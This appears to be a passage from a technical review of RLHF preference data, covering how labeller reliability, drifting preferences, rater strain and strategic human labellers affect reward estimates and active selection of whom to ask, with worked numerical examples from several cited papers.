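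Suppose the reward gap in a pair is always 2, and labellers have β = 1 in January and β = 0.5 in March. With equally many choices from both months, these are the estimated gaps:

| Method | Estimated gap |
|---|---|
| Pooled fit | 1.42 |
| January's choices given a tenth of the weight | 1.07 |
| A separate β for each month and a constant gap | 2.00 |

The discount moves the estimate further from the truth. But a program that tracked only β would fail in the opposite case, where labellers really have begun to value brevity, because it would discount the choices that reflect what people now want.

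Son and colleagues simulated sudden and gradual changes in preferences by switching the source of the labels, for example from one reward model to another or from one group's opinions to another's. They report that NS-DPO did significantly better than DPO when preferences changed and about as well when they did not. The simulations changed the reward, not the labellers' reliability, so they do not test whether the method copes with labellers who become noisier. A developer could use repeated anchors to find out which kind of change a real dataset contains before choosing between the two approaches.

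### A proposal about labellers under strain

Labellers who work under the same conditions may change together. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) hypothesise that prolonged stress or exposure to distressing material could alter which responses people prefer. They suggest that labellers under strain may favour responses that immediately acknowledge a user's feelings and offer unconditional validation. They present a plan for testing this hypothesis but do not claim direct evidence of the effect in people who compare language models' responses. The reports of strain they cite come mainly from content moderation and safety labelling.

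In their model, the reward depends on the labeller's state, so this is a change in the reward, not in β. Suppose people make a fraction f of the comparisons in the altered state, and this state raises the probability of choosing a certain kind of response by δ. The average probability then rises by f·δ. Nobody has measured f or δ, but if f = 0.2 and δ = 0.15, for example, a response that would have won 50% of comparisons wins 53%, and the fitted reward gap rises by 0.12. Collecting more data under the same conditions does not remove this shift. If the KL weight λ is 0.1, training would multiply the odds of the favoured response by exp(0.12/0.1), or about 3.3.

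Averaging does not remove the shift, even if labellers' states are independent. If the states are correlated, the average is also less precise. In one of the paper's examples, 1,000 people work in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 between the answers of people in the same group. They provide only as much information as 48 independent people would.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk say that if the data identify labellers, an audit should look for choices that drift within sessions and change at the same time across people, for example when the number of sensitive prompts rises. Without identities, an auditor could still look for sudden changes over time and for drift limited to certain topics. The hypothesis loses support if choices are stable once the auditor has accounted for topic, model version and instructions.

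The proposed pilot study would measure the emotional style of three successive versions of Tulu 3 8B, a publicly available language model, on 200 prompts. In that model's DPO stage, GPT-4o, not people, rated the newly generated comparisons. The paper presents the pilot as a check of its measures. The pilot would not test the central claim that exposure changes labellers' preferences, which the paper says would require records that only the companies have.

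A company with those records could test for the proposed change with repeated anchors, since agreement between labellers would not reveal a change common to many of them. If the change occurred, labellers should shift towards validating responses on anchors about distressing situations but not on anchors about neutral topics. If β had fallen instead, the logits would shrink on both kinds of anchor. However, detecting a shift from 50% to 53% at two standard errors takes about 2,200 independent comparisons in each period, or about 46,000 if the answers are as correlated as in the example above.

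## Choosing which labeller to ask

A program can use a reliability estimate to decide how much weight to give a choice that a labeller has already made, and to help decide whom to ask next. Liu and colleagues treat the second decision as a problem of experimental design, since every question uses up part of a limited budget. Always asking the labeller with the highest β works well for finding out which of two items is better, but it can be a poor way of finding out how much better.

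### What mistakes reveal

An error-free labeller's choices show only which item is better, so a program has to learn the size of the gap from mistakes. The table gives the information that one comparison provides about the gap when β is known, β²·p(1 − p), where p is the chance of a correct answer:

| β | Gap of 0.5 | Gap of 1 | Gap of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
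| 2 | 0.79 | 0.42 | 0.07 |
| 4 | 1.68 | 0.28 | 0.005 |
| 8 | 1.13 | 0.02 | 0.00001 |

When two options differ in reward by 2, a labeller with β = 1 provides about 20 times as much information as one with β = 4, who makes a mistake only once in 3,000 comparisons.

The best β for a gap d is 2.4/d, so the most informative labeller gets the pair right about 92% of the time. If all the labellers are right less often than that, the most reliable one is the most informative. OpenAI's contractors were right perhaps 84% of the time, judging roughly from how often they agreed. The most reliable labeller is therefore probably the best to ask on typical comparisons of language models' answers, and less reliable ones become useful only on easy pairs.

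### A rule for the next question

Barnett, Freedman and colleagues (2023), in *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers*, turned this idea into a selection rule. The reward is a weighted sum of an item's features. The program has a belief about the weights and knows every labeller's β. For each new pair, drawn at random, it takes four steps:

1. For each labeller, it uses the current belief to predict how likely each of the two answers is.
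2. It works out what the updated belief would be after each answer.
3. It calculates the error it would expect to have left, averaged over the two answers.
4. It asks the labeller with the lowest expected error and updates the belief with the actual answer.

One version of the rule measures error as the average squared distance between the weights in the belief and the true weights. The other uses the log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability of the true weights under the belief. Since the program doesn't know the true weights, it averages the error over its current belief about them.

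A small example shows how the rule works. Suppose the program considers only two possible values of the gap, each with probability one half. The table gives the expected squared error after one answer:

| Labeller asked | Gap is −2 or 2 | Gap is 1 or 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 8.00 | 2.00 |
| β = 0.5 | 6.29 | 1.91 |
| β = 1 | 3.36 | 1.82 |
| β = 2 | 0.57 | 1.88 |
| β = 4 | 0.01 | 1.98 |

If it is unclear which item is better, an answer from the labeller with β = 4 almost settles it. If the first item is known to be better but not by how much, the same labeller's answer is nearly useless, because they would pick the first item 98% of the time at a gap of 1 and almost always at a gap of 3. The labeller with β = 1 would pick it 73% of the time at a gap of 1 and 95% at a gap of 3, so their answer gives more information about the gap.

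The preferred β falls as the belief narrows, because a wide belief usually includes gaps of both signs, and one answer from a reliable labeller rules out half of them. Barnett and colleagues calculated the best β for a range of normally distributed beliefs. High values were best when the belief was wide or centred on zero, and values around 1 were best for some narrow beliefs that clearly favoured one item.

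They also prove that the belief converges to the true weights as the number of random comparisons grows, provided every β is positive and finite. On average, each answer lowers the log probability of any wrong set of weights, relative to that of the true weights, by the KL divergence between their predictions. This divergence is positive whenever the predictions differ, so the probability of the wrong weights tends to zero. If β = 0, all weights predict an even split, so answers can't distinguish them. If β is infinite, answers can't distinguish weights that rank every pair the same way, because their predictions are identical.

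The proof assumes that the pairs vary enough to expose every wrong set of weights. It also holds if the program picks labellers at random, so it doesn't show that the selection rule speeds up learning compared with random choice.

The evidence for faster learning comes from a simulation in which labellers compared restaurants. Each restaurant had scores from 1 to 10 for cleanliness and spiciness and either did or didn't cater for vegans. Each of these three features had a weight between −10 and 10. The 21 simulated labellers had β values evenly spaced from 0 to 4. Barnett and colleagues ran 100 comparisons and repeated this 100 times with new true weights, using the same pairs for every method. Both versions of the rule did better than always asking the labeller with the highest β, always asking the one with β = 1, or choosing at random. On average, the most informative β fell as the comparisons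 went on.

This set-up favours less reliable labellers. With these ranges, a typical gap between two restaurants is about 30, so even a labeller with β = 0.2 would pick the worse one only about once in 400 comparisons. The labeller with β = 4 makes almost no errors. The rule may have less of an advantage when most pairs are close.

### Choosing the pair as well

Barnett and colleagues drew the pairs at random to isolate the effect of choosing the labeller. The case for asking less reliable labellers is much weaker if the program can also choose the pair. A labeller with β = 4 errs as often at a reward gap of 0.5 as one with β = 1 does at a gap of 2. The more reliable labeller can therefore provide the same information if the program can find a pair whose features differ in the same way but by a quarter as much.

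Liu, Shi and Sun (2024), in *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, choose the pair and the labeller together. Their program picks the combination whose answer, added to those already collected, would give the Fisher information matrix for the reward's weights the largest determinant. This makes the region of plausible weights as small as possible. After each answer, the program refits the reward and chooses again. With enough data, this method estimates the weights at least as precisely, measured by the same determinant, as choosing only the pair or only the labeller. The theory assumes that each labeller's β is known for every category of question, though in practice the program can estimate it from earlier data.

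The paper also proves that the labeller with the highest β isn't necessarily the most informative. It concludes that developers should not rely only on lawyers and judges to compare answers to legal questions, because people from other fields can offer valuable insights. That doesn't follow from the theorem, because everybody in the model shares the same reward. A labeller with a lower β makes more mistakes in the model but doesn't bring a different point of view.

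### When the assumed β is wrong

Both methods infer the size of a gap from the rate of mistakes, so an error in β carries over directly to the gap. Suppose a labeller with β = 1 judges a pair with a gap of 2 many times and is right 88.1% of the time, a logit of 2. The program divides this logit by the β it assumes:

| Assumed β | Inferred gap |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 |
| 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 1 |

More comparisons only increase the program's confidence in the wrong reward gap. Adjusting the KL weight λ corrects the error if every labeller's β is wrong by the same factor, but not if only one labeller's β is wrong.

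Adding a second labeller may not help much, even if the program knows that labeller's β. Suppose the program assumes β = 2 for the first labeller, and a second labeller with β = 4 judges the same pair equally often. The second labeller is almost always right, which shows only that the gap isn't small. Fitting both labellers' choices together gives a gap of about 1.1, still far from the true gap of 2. The program depends on the less reliable labeller to learn the size of the gap, so its estimate of that labeller's β needs to be the most accurate.

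Because a selection rule sends different pairs to different labellers, wrong ratios between their β can also reverse the ranking of two items, as can happen in a pooled fit.

An error in the noise model has similar effects. A labeller with β = 4 who answers 10% of comparisons at random is right 95% of the time when the gap is 2. A program that ignores the random answers would estimate the gap as 0.73. Barnett and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis assumes that β is known and constant and that there are no systematic biases.

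### When asking has a price

Experts usually cost more than other labellers, and a program that keeps asking questions never gets to use the answers. Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues (2023), in *Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning*, include both costs in a model called the Hidden Utility Bandit. At each step, the program does one of two things:

- It uses one of several options, each of which produces different items with fixed but unknown frequencies. The program sees the item and receives its reward, but never learns how large the reward was.
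- It asks one labeller to compare a random pair of items and pays that labeller's fee.

The aim is to maximise total reward minus fees, with later amounts counting for less. Asking a question therefore means paying the fee and giving up the reward the program could have earned in that step.

An answer is worth more the longer the program will use it. Suppose there are two options, each of which always produces its own item. One item is better by 2, and either option is equally likely to be the one that produces it. The program can ask only one question. A labeller with β = 4 is almost certain to be right, which adds about 1 per use compared with guessing. A labeller with β = 0.5 is right 73% of the time and adds 0.46. Ignoring discounting, the more reliable labeller's answer is worth 54 more if 100 uses remain, but only about 5 more if 10 remain. If that labeller charges 20 more, the extra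 fee is worth paying only when 100 uses remain.

Freedman and colleagues' method, Active Teacher Selection, keeps a probability distribution over the items' rewards and the options' frequencies. At each step, it simulates many possible futures and takes the action with the highest estimated total reward. Barnett and colleagues' rule considers only the next question and ignores fees.

The method treats β as known, so Freedman and colleagues first estimate the ratios between the labellers' β values by asking every labeller about the same pair. In simulations with true values of 0.01 and 1, the mean squared error was 0.061 with the larger estimate set to 1. Freedman and colleagues call this accurate, but the typical error is about 0.25. The estimates are precise enough to recognise a labeller who is nearly guessing, but not to measure a small β.

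### Professors and vaccine tests

In the first test of Active Teacher Selection, the program recommended academic conferences to a student who found some kinds of paper more relevant than others. It could ask three simulated professors, with β of 0, 0.01 and 50, and there was no penalty for asking. Freedman and colleagues ran 20 versions of the task 25 times each, with 1,000 steps per run. The method earned more discounted reward than programs that explored for a fixed 50, 100 or 200 steps and then stopped learning, and it estimated the papers' relevance more accurately. A version that could choose when to ask but not whom usually failed to find the best conference.

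The professors differed far more in reliability than most real labellers do. When one paper was 7 points more relevant than another, the professor with β = 0.01 would prefer it only 51.7% of the time. The fixed schedules used only this professor's answers, so their worse results could come from the rigid schedule or from the poor labeller. Freedman and colleagues suggest that this professor's mistakes can sometimes be more informative than the near-perfect professor's answers. But it would take about 40,000 of this professor's answers to measure a gap in relevance to within one point, so this can hardly explain the results of runs with 1,000 steps.

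When the professors did charge, higher fees made the program ask less often and find the best conference more slowly. Its overall performance fell slightly.

The second experiment simulated a vaccine trial in which COVID-19 tests replaced the labellers. The options were a symptom survey (β = 0.36, $1.20), an antigen test (β = 1.32, $42) and a laboratory test (β = 2.54, $62). Active Teacher Selection identified the best vaccine with few tests, while fixed schedules also identified it but used many more. Vaccinating at random without testing earned slightly more reward but never identified the best vaccine.

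The prices of the tests had little influence here. On the scale of the reward, they ranged from 0.006 to 0.31, while each step used on a patient was worth between 5 and 7.5 on average. Whichever test the program chose, it therefore lost more reward by using up a step than by paying for the test. Both simulations also involved only three kinds of item, so the program could keep an explicit belief about every reward. Freedman and colleagues say that a reward network would need approximate beliefs, which they leave to future work.

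### Measuring labellers or measuring rewards

Questions that measure a labeller may reveal nothing new about the reward. Suppose a project has ten labellers, five careful ones with β = 2 and five who guess. It gives each of them five anchor comparisons with a gap of 2 and keeps only those who make no mistakes. A careful labeller passes 91% of the time and a guesser 3% of the time, so nearly everyone who remains is careful. The test uses 50 comparisons. With a budget of 1,000 comparisons, about 920 of the remaining 950 would come from careful labellers, compared with 500 if the project had tested nobody. With a budget of 100, the test would gain nothing. Measuring each β to within 15% would take about 100 anchors per labeller, which makes sense only for people who will label many comparisons.

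A program can also learn about labellers and rewards from the same comparisons. *Bayesian Decision Process for Cost-Efficient Dynamic Ranking via Crowdsourcing* (Chen, Jiao and Lin, 2016) uses the flip model of Crowd-BT. Its program keeps a Beta distribution over each labeller's q, the probability of a correct report, and a joint distribution over the items' rewards. It always chooses the pair and labeller whose next answer is expected to improve the ranking's accuracy most.

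In this model, among labellers with q above one half, the one with the highest q is always the most informative about a given pair. A labeller with q = 1 still makes mistakes that reveal the gap, because they follow the Bradley-Terry model. The argument for asking less reliable labellers therefore depends on the slope model. In a simulation with 15 labellers whose q ranged from 0.4 to 1, the program sent more pairs to the more reliable ones.

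The method also ranked items better than random selection in simulations, though the two were about equal at first, before it had learned which labellers were reliable. With 100 items and 50 labellers, random selection did better than Crowd-BT's selection rule, which did not balance the two kinds of learning well. On 7,898 real comparisons of reading difficulty by 217 people, the new method's advantage was largest when few comparisons had been collected, and Crowd-BT eventually caught up. Choosing one question took 41 seconds with 100 items and 50 labellers, so choosing a thousand would take over 11 hours.

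Under any such policy, if the program underestimates someone's β and stops asking them, it collects no data that could correct the estimate. A careful labeller with unusual values can be dropped in the same way. Freedman and colleagues warn that biased estimates could exclude whole groups of people, and suggest auditing the estimates and setting fairness limits on who gets the questions. Assigning some comparisons at random would also keep everyone's estimate up to date, although detecting even a halving of β takes about 50 anchors before the change and 50 after it.

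### Labellers who want influence

Once reliability scores determine influence, labellers have a reason to try to raise their scores. Hao and Duan (2024), in *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning*, study labellers who report a probability that one response is better than another. The system averages these reports, using a weight for each labeller, and trains the language model on the result. It later observes from customers' experience which response was really preferred. It then multiplies each labeller's weight by

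1 − α × (average squared difference between the reports and the outcomes),

where α sets how quickly weights fall.

Under squared error, labellers who want to keep a high weight do best by reporting their true beliefs. A labeller who believes that the first response is better with probability 0.7 expects an error of 0.21 from reporting 0.7 and 0.30 from reporting 1. For five labellers and 100 rounds, Hao and Duan's formula sets α to about 0.12. If the belief of 0.7 is accurate, a labeller who always reports 1 ends up with about a third of the weight of one who always reports 0.7.

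Hao and Duan prove that the system's total squared error exceeds that of the best single labeller by an amount that grows only with the square root of the number of rounds, so the average excess per round approaches zero. If the system weights all labellers equally, the average excess may not approach zero, because the system never learns which labellers are reliable. Taking the median report also fails in their model, because each labeller wants the system to select their own report, and so they all converge on a common value that may be unrelated to their beliefs.

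The guarantee of honesty depends on what labellers want. Hao and Duan assume that each labeller maximises the sum of their own weights over all rounds, but a labeller who cares about the current result may still exaggerate. Suppose five labellers have equal weights, one believes 0.7 and the other four report 0.4. If the first labeller honestly reports 0.7, the average is 0.46. Reporting 1 raises it to 0.52, which is closer to the result that labeller wants. In the last round, labellers have no future weight to lose, so nothing discourages them from exaggerating.

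The mechanism also treats a labeller's preference as a forecast of what customers will prefer. A labeller whose values differ from the customers' would have to set those values aside to keep their weight. Hao and Duan generated the labellers' preferences and the true outcomes at random in their simulations, so they tested how the weights behave but not whether real people would report honestly.

Most preference datasets contain no later outcome to check a labeller against. Methods that instead estimate β from agreement with the learned reward are easier to manipulate. A labeller who wants shorter answers could raise their β by voting with the expected majority on pairs they don't care about, then use the extra influence on pairs where length matters.
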